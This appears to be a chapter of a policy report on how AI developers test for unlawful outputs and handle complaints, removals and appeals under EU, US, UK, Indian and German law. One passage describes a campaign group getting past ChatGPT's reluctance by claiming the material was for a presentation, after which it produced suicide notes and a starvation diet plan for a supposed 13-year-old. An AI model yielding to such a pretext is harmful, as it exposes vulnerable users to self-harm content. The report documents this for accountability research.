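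This gives testers only limited protection. The exception in the ban depends on national law, and a recital cannot add a defence to a country's criminal code. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. The recital also covers authorities that generate such material to investigate, prevent or prosecute crime, but it does not mention a developer that generates abuse images to train a better classifier. A developer needs legal advice in the country where it runs the test, and possibly in the country where it stores the results.

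The British government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a "Technology Testing Defence", which lets a minister authorise relevant organisations to possess child abuse image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what a model can do. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences.

The Act lets the minister authorise testers but does not itself authorise any company. A developer cannot rely on the defence until it has permission, and it should check what that permission covers. The factsheet mentions possessing a generator, but a full test would also produce images, and making those is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The factsheet's assurance that the new offence of possessing or supplying a generator "will not criminalise AI developers" covers only the generator, not the images.

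Without permission, a developer can still test parts of the system. It can submit forbidden requests with image generation disconnected and count how many the text filter refuses. It can also test an age classifier on ordinary photographs and a nudity classifier on lawful pictures of adults. But a system may pass both classifier tests and still fail to recognise the two features when they appear together. None of these tests shows what the generator would have produced.

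Testing is easier under the intimate-image ban because adults can consent. A developer can recruit volunteers, obtain their explicit consent to each kind of edit, and test the system on their photographs. The volunteers may not resemble the people abusers target, so this test is also partial.

### Errors outside the test set

Even a large, well-labelled sample reflects the law only as it stood when the items were labelled. A British test set from 2025 might label a private request for a fake nude of an adult as lawful, but since February 2026 the request itself can be an offence. The developer therefore has to relabel old items whenever the law changes, or it will count answers based on the old law as correct when it measures the error rate.

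Language also changes. People who want forbidden material invent new code words once a filter detects the old ones, so a system's score on a fixed test set can keep improving while the system gets worse in use. Fresh random samples help only if the lawyers recognise the new slang. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that even emojis can mean different things in different languages.

Missing context is harder to detect because it can mislead the lawyers and the classifier in the same way. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of a post reading "yes, let's do that", which looks innocent unless the reader knows it answers an antisemitic message. If the developer's sample contains only the reply, both lawyers will call it lawful, and the test will count the system's decision to allow it as correct. The developer can reduce this problem by sampling whole conversations, though this intrudes somewhat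 on users' privacy.

Finally, a company that writes the labels also decides what counts as a mistake. This applies both to system cards and to the question banks that Chinese developers prepare for their official pass rates. Anthropic defines its classifiers' false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". It deliberately blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs, for instance, while acknowledging that some people have innocent reasons to look for them. Under that definition, blocking those people is not a false positive, and Anthropic's false-positive rate would not rise if it decided to block another kind of lawful request.

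## Acting on complaints that an output is unlawful

A complaint can give the developer evidence that its classifiers and lawyers lack. The woman in an edited photograph knows whether she consented to the edit, and a man whom a chatbot calls a fraudster usually knows whether that is true. But complainants can be mistaken or dishonest, and some laws give a company only hours to judge whether a complaint is accurate.

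### From report to decision

The developer first needs a reporting form that outsiders can use, because the person an output harms is often not a customer. The US Federal Trade Commission's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, written to online platforms about intimate images, advises them to make reporting easy for people without accounts. It also recommends giving each report a number, so that everyone involved knows which image they are discussing. On the form, the developer should ask for a link to the output or a copy of it, the prompt if the complainant knows it, and the reason the output is unlawful. The developer should never ask for a copy of a child abuse image, since sending one can be a crime.

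How carefully a developer checks who sent a complaint should depend on what it alleges. The sender's identity hardly matters in a report of child abuse imagery, and EU law lets people report it without giving a name. A report that someone did not consent to an image is much stronger evidence when it comes from the person depicted, or someone acting for them, than from a stranger. Demanding a passport would stop some impostors, but it would also deter victims and leave the developer storing identity documents alongside sexual images. It makes more sense to ask for proof only when a report looks suspicious.

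The reviewer then has to see the output. This is easy if the complainant supplies a link, but with a private chat there may be only a description or a screenshot, which anyone can fake. The reviewer can enter the same prompt, but the answer varies from one attempt to the next. If a false statement appears in a share q of answers, the chance that it appears in none of n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. A statement that appears in 5% of answers has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts, and the reviewer needs 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The answer may also depend on the model version, the user's saved preferences and the web pages the system consulted. So failing to reproduce an output doesn't show that the complaint is false.

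For complaints about intimate images, the reviewer should rely on a saved copy or the account's logs, because running the prompt again would create another fake nude of the complainant.

A complaint is itself evidence for the reviewer that an output is unlawful, though its value varies greatly by offence. In the earlier invented figures, 70% of the intimate images that a classifier correctly identified were made without consent. Suppose the people depicted complain about 10% of those images and 0.2% of the images made with their consent, perhaps because they regret agreeing. About 99% of the images they complain about then lack consent. Of the damaging claims about named people, 20% were false and otherwise unlawful in the earlier figures. If the people named complain about 10% of those and 4% of the rest, only 38% of the claims they complain about are unlawful, because people also object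 to accurate accounts of what they did.

A developer can therefore reasonably remove a fake nude because the person depicted asks, but it should ask for more than a denial before suppressing an accusation. A court record or a newspaper's correction would be enough.

### What "removal" can mean

A host that accepts a complaint deletes a file, but a model doesn't store its possible answers as files, so the developer has to choose what to remove. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists measures the company may take, including disabling the sharing of an item, blocking a search result, restricting a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with their own instructions) and closing an account. These limit what people can reach or who can use the system, but they don't change what the model can produce. The table compares some common measures.

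| Measure | What it stops | What can still happen | Lawful material at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared link | Access to that copy | Someone generates the output again | The rest of the conversation |
| Match the image's digital fingerprint | Later uploads of the same image | The model makes a new, similar image | Very little |
| Refuse edits of one person's face | Most edits of that person | The face matcher misses a photograph | Her own holiday pictures, and people who look like her |
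| Block a name | Answers containing that name | The model describes the person without the name | True statements, and people who share the name |
| Supply a correction | Most repetitions of a known falsehood | An unusual question brings it back | Little, if the correction is accurate |
| Retrain the model | Many repetitions | The model recombines other things it knows | Related knowledge that the model loses |

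Fingerprints work much better for hosts than for developers. If a user asks for the same edit twice, the generator normally produces two images with different pixels, and a fingerprint of one may not match the other.

Filtering out a person's name stops a chatbot from repeating a false claim about them, but it also blocks true statements about them and answers about anyone else with that name. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In December 2024 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name or one of several others. The name "David Mayer" had caused the same failure, which OpenAI attributed to a mistake by one of its tools.

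Suppose 1,000 answers a month would mention a particular name, and 50 of them would repeat a defamatory claim. A filter on the name would stop all 50 but also block 950 lawful answers, so its precision would be 5%. A filter that blocks only answers containing both the name and a word such as "bribery" would block fewer lawful answers, but it would still block an accurate account of the bribery scandal.

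In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking everything else about the person. Developers have better options when a chatbot retrieves outside material before answering, because they can add a correction to that material without changing the model.

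Retraining the model is slow and expensive, and it may not work. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) argues that deleting information from a model does not guarantee that the model will never produce similar content, because it can generalise from what remains. A model trained without any photograph of a particular woman can still produce a fake nude of her from a photograph that a user uploads.

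It is usually best to disable the reported copy at once and take longer over any wider filter. Before switching on a filter, the developer can run it on a random sample of recent requests and count the lawful ones it would block.

The developer should record the report, the output, the model version, the rule it applied, the decision and the time of each step. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) recommends similar records in case a regulator or judge asks about a decision months later. The developer should also set a review date for each filter, because a filter may keep blocking a name long after a new model has stopped making the mistake.

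### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act sets the EU's general rule on complaints. It requires hosting services to let anyone report specific items they consider illegal. The reporting form must let senders include an explanation, the item's exact location (such as a web address), their name and email address, and a statement that they believe the report is accurate and complete.

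The host must confirm receipt, decide, and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. If it used software to process the report or make the decision, it must disclose that. Article 16 sets no deadline in hours or days, but the decision must be "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective". Lawyers are still working out what this requires. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)* asks, for instance, whether a diligent platform must enforce its own community standards as well.

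A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of" its users, and a chatbot only partly fits this definition. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts and the custom GPTs they build, but not the model's answers, because users don't provide them. Even the claim about prompts is disputable, since few people think of asking a question as a request for storage.

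Shared conversations are harder to classify. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that a shared link doesn't make ChatGPT an "online platform", a kind of host with extra duties, because strangers can't find the conversation through a public directory. But Article 16 covers all hosts, not just platforms. When a user creates a shared link, OpenAI stores the conversation at the user's request, and the user wrote part of it. A court could well treat the whole page as hosted content.

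The European Commission has since put ChatGPT in another category, announcing on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it was a "very large online search engine". OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the six months to the end of September, far above the 45 million at which the Act's rules for the largest services apply. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can respond to prompts.

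From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. But the designation doesn't settle whether Article 16 applies, because the Digital Services Act doesn't state whether search engines are hosts. Lorente and Gardhouse think they are, but acknowledge that scholars disagree.

It also leaves the status of ordinary chat unclear. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. They see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. OpenAI would then have to study the risks of unlawful answers, but that duty would not by itself require it to decide an individual's complaint about one.

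OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, so Europeans can complain about an answer whatever its legal status. It is less certain that the company must reply. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself at a shared link has a good claim to a decision under Article 16. Her claim is weak if the image exists only in someone else's private chat, and she would have no web address to put in the complaint. The EU's ban on nudification systems covers private outputs too, but it only creates a duty to fix the system.

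### Deadlines of 48 hours or less

Lawmakers have set much stricter deadlines for intimate images. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires a covered platform to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or their representative, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual.

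This duty is broader than the crime in the same Act. To convict someone of publishing a fake nude of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that publication caused harm or was meant to, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The rules for a removal request include neither requirement. A politician could therefore use the process to request the removal of a news photograph, even though publishing it might not be a crime.

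Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the image no right to send a counter-notice. It also has no penalty for false requests. It protects platforms from liability for removing lawful images in good faith, as long as the facts made the publication appear unlawful. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but regards the Act as a tool of mass censorship. That criticism is too strong for fake nudes, because a complaint is good evidence and the lost speech is usually worth little. It is fairer as a warning about journalism, or about any picture that an impostor wants removed.

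Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The removal duty covers only services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. X is such a forum, so the South Carolina woman could use the Act against an image that Grok posted there. A general image editor that shows its results only to the person who asked probably isn't such a forum. National Law Review lists generative tools among the services whose status under the Act is unclear.

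One company may run both kinds of service. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains that the test seems to apply to each service separately. For example, OpenAI's "Explore" feed, where users can publish content and others can like it, looks much more like a forum than a private ChatGPT conversation does.

The FTC is already applying the Act to some developers. The day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) warned 12 providers of nudify tools that it had reason to believe they were covered platforms and had failed to comply. The warning letters are not formal findings. Even if the FTC is right, a removal process does little about images made with a private nudify app, because deleting the app's copy doesn't delete the one on the user's phone.

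In February 2026 the British government announced that it, too, would require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, by amending the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The plan builds on the Online Safety Act, so the deadline presumably wouldn't apply to a private chatbot outside that Act either.

India's deadlines are far shorter. Under rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, an online intermediary has two hours, down from 24, to act when someone complains about a nude or sexual image of themselves or an electronic impersonation, including a doctored image. For other unlawful content, it has three hours after a court order or an official government notice, down from 36. The rules also apply directly to some developers, because they require intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content to use technical measures against unlawful output.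 A developer might argue, though, that it isn't an intermediary when its own model generates the answer.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does it reach AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 16 | A report of illegal content | None fixed | For content they host, such as custom GPTs and probably shared chats |
| US, Take It Down Act | A valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours | Only if the service is a forum or regularly offers such images |
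| UK, 2026 plan | A report of an intimate image | 48 hours | Probably not for private chatbots |
| India, 2026 rules | A personal complaint about a nude or impersonating image | 2 hours | If they count as intermediaries |
| India, 2026 rules | A court order or government notice | 3 hours | If they count as intermediaries |

These limits largely determine how a company staffs the work. Even the American deadline requires somebody to work at weekends, because there are 64 hours between five o'clock on Friday and nine on Monday. A team that works 40 hours a week is at work less than a quarter of the time, so it can't meet a two-hour limit without night shifts or automatic removal. A small developer will probably choose automatic removal.

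### How hosts respond to bad complaints

Companies have often accepted complaints that a few minutes' reading would have shown to be false. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers. The copyright had expired long before, as the page made clear. The group then complained from a Hotmail address in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights. Seven of the ten providers removed the text, and one also sent the complainant its customer's personal details.

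In a similar test for India's Centre for Internet and Society in 2011, Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven intermediaries, and six removed more than the law required. India's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that intermediaries need to act only on a court order or government notice, so the three-hour limit in the 2026 rules starts when they receive one. But a private complaint still triggers the two-hour rule for intimate images.

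Seventeen companies are a tiny sample. Because the researchers designed the complaints to be bad, the tests show how easily a false complaint could succeed, but not how many real complaints were false. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield came closer to measuring that in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They examined by hand a random sample of 1,826 from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them to Google's web search.

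In 4.2% of the requests, the material complained about plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million requests in the full six-month set. Another 28.4% were clearly questionable, for example because the use might have been lawful or the request did not properly identify the material. These figures are for requests, not removals, and a questionable request may still concern a real infringement. Some companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed admitted removing material when they were unsure, because they feared liability.

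Much of this also applies to AI. Anyone with an email address can still complain on behalf of an invented society, and a language model can now write a persuasive legal complaint in seconds. Copyright owners' software sent many of the flawed requests in the American sample, and if a developer also uses software to check complaints, that software could make the same mistakes.

But accepting a bad complaint can do more damage when an AI developer does it than when a host does. The Dutch providers each removed one copy of Multatuli's text, and readers could still find it elsewhere. If a developer responds to a complaint by blocking Multatuli's name, none of the system's users can get answers about him. The Dutch customer could also see that the page was gone and object, while users of a filtered chatbot may not know that a complaint caused the refusal.

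In *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement*, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec (2022) used a laboratory game to test a way to reduce over-removal. Participants played either hosts that decided whether to remove content or the creators of that content. When creators could take a removal to an independent body, and the host had to pay if it lost, hosts made fewer wrongful removals and creators contested more of them. The EU adopted a similar rule, which requires online platforms to pay the dispute body's fees when they lose.

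The experiment supports the earlier argument for making wrongful blocks more expensive. It is less useful for AI outputs, because the remedy depends on a creator who knows about the removal and cares enough to object, while a refused user usually rewords the request instead of objecting.

### What happened under Germany's NetzDG

Social networks rejected most of the complaints they received under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in the first half of 2018, the law's first six months in full operation, according to their own reports. The law had looked likely to cause large-scale over-removal because it combined a 24-hour limit for removing manifestly unlawful posts with fines of up to €50 million, although the fines were only for systematic failures.

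| Network | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |

In *Germany's NetzDG* (2018), William Echikson and Olivia Knodt concluded from such figures that the law had not pushed networks into removing content before checking whether it was unlawful. The German government's 2020 evaluation also found no clear evidence of over-removal.

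According to the figures, the networks weren't simply removing whatever people reported, as the Dutch providers had done with Multatuli. But we can't tell from the figures whether the removals were right, because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the reported posts were unlawful. If 5% of the items reported to Twitter were unlawful, or about 13,200, then at least 54% of the 28,645 items it removed would have been lawful.

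Marc Liesching and colleagues thought over-removal was likely, according to their study *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (2021). They found that the social networks checked complaints against their own community standards first and removed most of the offending posts on that basis, so they decided few cases under the statute. A developer that uses one broad policy in place of the law would produce the same pattern.

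A 2024 report by the Future of Free Speech, a research centre, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Its legal experts judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them lawful, depending on the country and the network, with the highest figure for Facebook in Germany. These figures don't measure how much lawful speech NetzDG caused companies to delete, because comments also disappear for other reasons. Commenters delete their own comments, page owners remove insults and advertisements, and networks enforce rules unrelated to NetzDG.

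The better lesson for AI developers is that what the law penalizes affects how companies handle complaints. Hosts that risked liability for each item accepted absurd complaints, while German networks that risked fines for bad procedures rejected most of the complaints they received. But the German networks were also much larger and could afford lawyers, so the type of penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

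Facebook's low total in the table points to a different problem, which is that a company can keep its removals low by making it difficult to complain. Facebook's form for NetzDG complaints was harder to find than its ordinary reporting button, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for publishing incomplete figures on complaints.

### Twenty reports to OpenAI

A developer can also fail to answer a complaint. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In September 2025, its researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. To get past the chatbot's reluctance, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT's responses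 included fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day.

The next day the researchers reported the 20 worst answers separately, through a form that OpenAI recommended in its article on the Digital Services Act. After two weeks they had received one reply. It arrived on the seventh day, did not identify the report it concerned and offered no further steps.

The researchers judged all 20 answers harmful but did not assess whether any were unlawful, and possibly none were. The test is good evidence that OpenAI handled these reports badly, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI left illegal content in place.

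It also does not clearly show a breach of Article 16. If the reports counted as notices under that article, OpenAI should have at least confirmed receipt of each one. But the researchers chose the form's category for violence and self-harm and complained of harm, whereas Article 16 concerns content that the sender considers illegal. The model also generated the answers in a private conversation, and Lorente and Gardhouse would not treat such answers as hosted content.

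All 20 reports came from the same account on the same day, so this is closer to one test than to 20. The lack of a reply also doesn't prove that nobody read them. OpenAI's current policy is to tell people "as appropriate" whether it has acted on their report, so it can still choose not to answer. For a frightened parent or a real 13-year-old, getting no answer is little better than having the report go unread.

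The takedown studies and this test describe opposite failures, and a developer can easily commit both. For example, it may block a politician's name after one letter from a lawyer but ignore a child's report about a diet, because only the lawyer is likely to sue.

### What a complaint does to liability

A complaint changes the developer's legal position even when no statute sets a deadline, as in defamation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI without first asking for a correction.

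A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had suffered no loss. It also counted against Walters that he had not complained to OpenAI. As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he had no evidence that anyone at the company was aware of it. He also could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law because he had not requested a correction.

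Suppose instead that Walters had sent OpenAI the real court papers, and that a month later ChatGPT had repeated the accusation to an employer who believed it and cancelled his contract. OpenAI could no longer claim that it didn't know the accusation was false, and Walters would have a loss to prove. He still might not win, because the company could again point to its warnings, or show that it had tried to fix the problem and that the model had produced the claim in a new form.

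A bare denial would have helped him less, because American courts don't expect a publisher to believe everyone who disputes an accusation. The complaint has to contain something that would make a sensible reviewer doubt the statement. In most American states a private individual need only prove negligence, so even a less detailed warning could make a repetition more foreseeable and harder to excuse.

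Robby Starbuck's case against Google may test this, since he alleges that its systems kept making false statements about him after he complained to the company. In such a case, the developer's records can help its defense by showing that it investigated promptly and corrected what it could, but they can also help the plaintiff by showing the exact day it learned that the statement was false.

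## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

Whatever a developer decides about a complaint, someone may think it decided wrongly. A user whose picture disappears will want to know why, and a woman who reports a fake nude will want to know why it is still online a week later. The EU's Digital Services Act gives both of them ways to challenge the company. But its drafters had social media posts in mind, and the remedies are poorly suited to a chatbot's refusals.

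### From an explanation to a court

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user's content, payments, access or account because something the user provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term applied, and the ways to challenge it. It must also disclose any use of software to find the content or make the decision. The service need not send a statement to a user it can't contact or to a sender of deceptive bulk advertising.

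The statement should name a complainant only when strictly necessary. Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that someone accused of defamation needs to know whose reputation is at stake, while someone who posted a child abuse image does not need to know who reported it.

If the service is an online platform and the company running it is not small, the user then has at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge. Software may write the original statement of reasons, but under Article 20 the company may not leave decisions on these complaints to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise them.

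Article 21 also lets the user go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified, with or without complaining to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. A platform that loses pays the body's fees, and the user pays little or nothing either way. A user can sue at any stage if national law gives them a claim.

### What an AI user can challenge

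An AI user has more or fewer of these remedies depending on what the company took away and whether that part of the service legally counts as a host or a platform.

| What the user loses | Statement of reasons | Internal complaint and outside body |
|---|---|---|
| A refused answer | Probably not | Probably not |
| A link to a shared conversation | Probably | Doubtful |
| A custom GPT in OpenAI's public store | Yes | Probably |
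| An account, because of what the user typed or uploaded | Probably | Only if the service counts as a platform |
| An account, because the user lives in an unsupported country | Probably not | Probably not |

A user usually has nothing to appeal when a model refuses, because Article 17 protects information the user provided, and a refusal withholds text the model would have written.

But the user did provide the prompt, and a company that won't answer it arguably suspends its service "in part", which Article 17 lists as a restriction. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lends this argument some support. It explains that the company counts even a warning to a user as a suspension of the service, and a refusal takes more away from the user than a warning does.

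On that reading, however, a developer would have to send a statement of reasons for every prompt it refused. The invented service with 10 million requests a day would have to send 109,400 statements a day if it used its first filter. Developers don't read the Act this way. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the safeguards trained into its models protect parts of Claude.ai that fall outside the Act, and OpenAI does not include refused answers in its list of enforcement actions.

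Even if the existing remedy applied, it would not help much. Article 20 requires a company to reverse a wrong decision, which for a platform means restoring the post. A developer would have to generate a new answer, perhaps weeks after the user needed it.

Users who share things have better access to appeals. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the builder of a restricted GPT can appeal through a link in the notification email. During the review, the builder can't edit or share the GPT but may still be able to use it privately. OpenAI emails the outcome.

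When OpenAI closes an account, its general policy promises less than Article 17 requires. The policy says the company "may notify" the user and "may reassess" the decision. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 goes further, saying that the company generally offers people whose accounts it has closed an appeal, which a person reviews.

The 2024 report also suggests that these appeals rarely involve questions of law. OpenAI checks content against its own terms first, and considers the law only if the content passes and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. All the restrictions it made on its own initiative that year were under its terms. Similarly, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced company terms. A user who appeals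 is therefore arguing about the company's rule, and can win or lose without anyone deciding whether the content was lawful.

### The person depicted or defamed

Someone who reports illegal content to a platform can appeal its decision in the same ways as the person who posted it. If the South Carolina woman lived in the EU and X left the Grok image up after her report, X would have to tell her so and explain how to challenge the decision. She could complain to X, go to an outside body, or do both. The Act doesn't expressly entitle her to X's reasons, but Husovec argues that it should be read as doing so, because she could hardly appeal an unexplained decision.

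Suppose instead that X removes the image and the user who requested the image complains. Article 20 does not require X to hear from the woman shown in it before restoring it. X should ask her anyway, since she is the one who knows whether she consented.

These procedures all start with a report, so they do little about an image in a stranger's private chat. The woman depicted would instead have to go to court or to the authority that enforces the ban on nudification systems.

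A right to appeal can also have little effect. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers appeals against the outcomes of earlier reports to the company, which owns the blogging site Tumblr. Of 161 appeals, Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid.

With defamation, the users may be the ones who have no say. ChatGPT would not write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. The people who asked about him had posted nothing, so Article 17 probably gave them no right to be told why the answer stopped.

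### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The first row below comes from Anthropic (2025), the second from the January update by Anthropic (2026) and the third from the July update by Anthropic (2026). The last two columns are ratios calculated from those figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
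|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, and for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, so these figures don't measure unlawful output. A successful appeal may mean only that the company was wrong about where someone lived. The figures also leave out refusals, which most chatbot users encounter far more often than bans.

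Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed barely changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more generous, or it may have started banning a different sort of account. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

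The process probably discourages some appeals. Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach the appeal form. It sets no deadline for its reply and says on its help page that replies are taking longer than usual.

### How many of the bans were wrong?

The 3.3% for late 2025 is the share of appeals received that led to a reversal, because Anthropic doesn't report how many appeals it decided. If Anthropic had decided only half of the 52,000 appeals by the time it counted, the reversal rate would be 6.5%. Neither figure is an error rate for all bans, so the 3.3% doesn't show that about 97% of the bans were right.

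A larger problem is that 96% of banned users never appealed. Assume that reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban. Then:

*wrongful bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)*

Anthropic publishes the number of reversals but neither of the two shares. The table shows three invented pairs of shares, each consistent with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

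| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all 1.45 million bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 3,800 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 34,000 | 2.3% |
| 4% | 25% | 170,000 | 11.7% |

The last row requires only that wrongly banned users appeal about as often as everyone else, and that reviewers miss three mistakes in four. Somebody who can open another account in two minutes, or who also uses a competitor's chatbot, has little reason to appeal.

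Even if the reviewers had decided every appeal correctly, the figures would show only that at least 1,700 bans, or 0.1%, were wrong. They would still be consistent with every unappealed ban being wrong too, which would raise the share to about 97%. Nobody should believe it is that high, but the reason has to come from something other than the appeals.

Anthropic could cheaply estimate the share of its bans that are wrong by having a separate team re-examine a random sample. If the team found 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true share would probably be between 1% and 3%. Appeals would still help the company find out what kind of mistakes it was making.

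### Reversal rates on the large platforms

Large platforms reverse their own decisions much more often. According to the European Commission, they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the Act's first two years. The platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common EU template, which makes them easier to compare. In his blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the figures from these reports and finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome, or 39.1%.

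The nine services with outcomes in his table account for 41.2 million complaints. Weighting their success rates by volume gives 39.3%, so the total is at least consistent with the figures for each service. The total excludes Google Search, because Google reported 17.8 million complaints but not how many succeeded.

The average conceals a huge spread:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
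| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The marketplaces have the highest reversal rates, perhaps because a seller can often settle a dispute by sending a missing document. A company can have a low rate because its first decisions are good, because its reviewers simply confirm them, or because many of the appeals are hopeless. The rates therefore don't show that YouTube moderates better than TikTok, or that Anthropic, at 10.6%, is more careful than TikTok. Anthropic and TikTok also review different kinds of decisions.

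The design of the appeal also matters. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta's appeals don't let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, Meta's reviewers have mostly been looking at the same material twice, which makes them unlikely to discover missing context.

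### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Hardly anyone takes a dispute outside the company. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. He suggests that the strongest cases may be more likely to get this far, or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently.

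Another explanation is that platforms often don't supply the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. According to its *Transparency Report*, it did this 7,378 times between April 2025 and March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where it saw the content, it overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions and upheld 1,193.

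Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which someone reviewed the content. The 59% figure is the better measure of how well the platforms had judged, and it varies by type of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

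These users chose to bring a dispute, so even the 59% is not the platforms' overall error rate. The evidence is thinnest on account suspensions, the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's bans. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but in nearly all of them it never got the content it needed. One explanation for some of the gaps comes from a YouTube spokesperson, who said in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. YouTube and the Centre have since made a data-sharing agreement.

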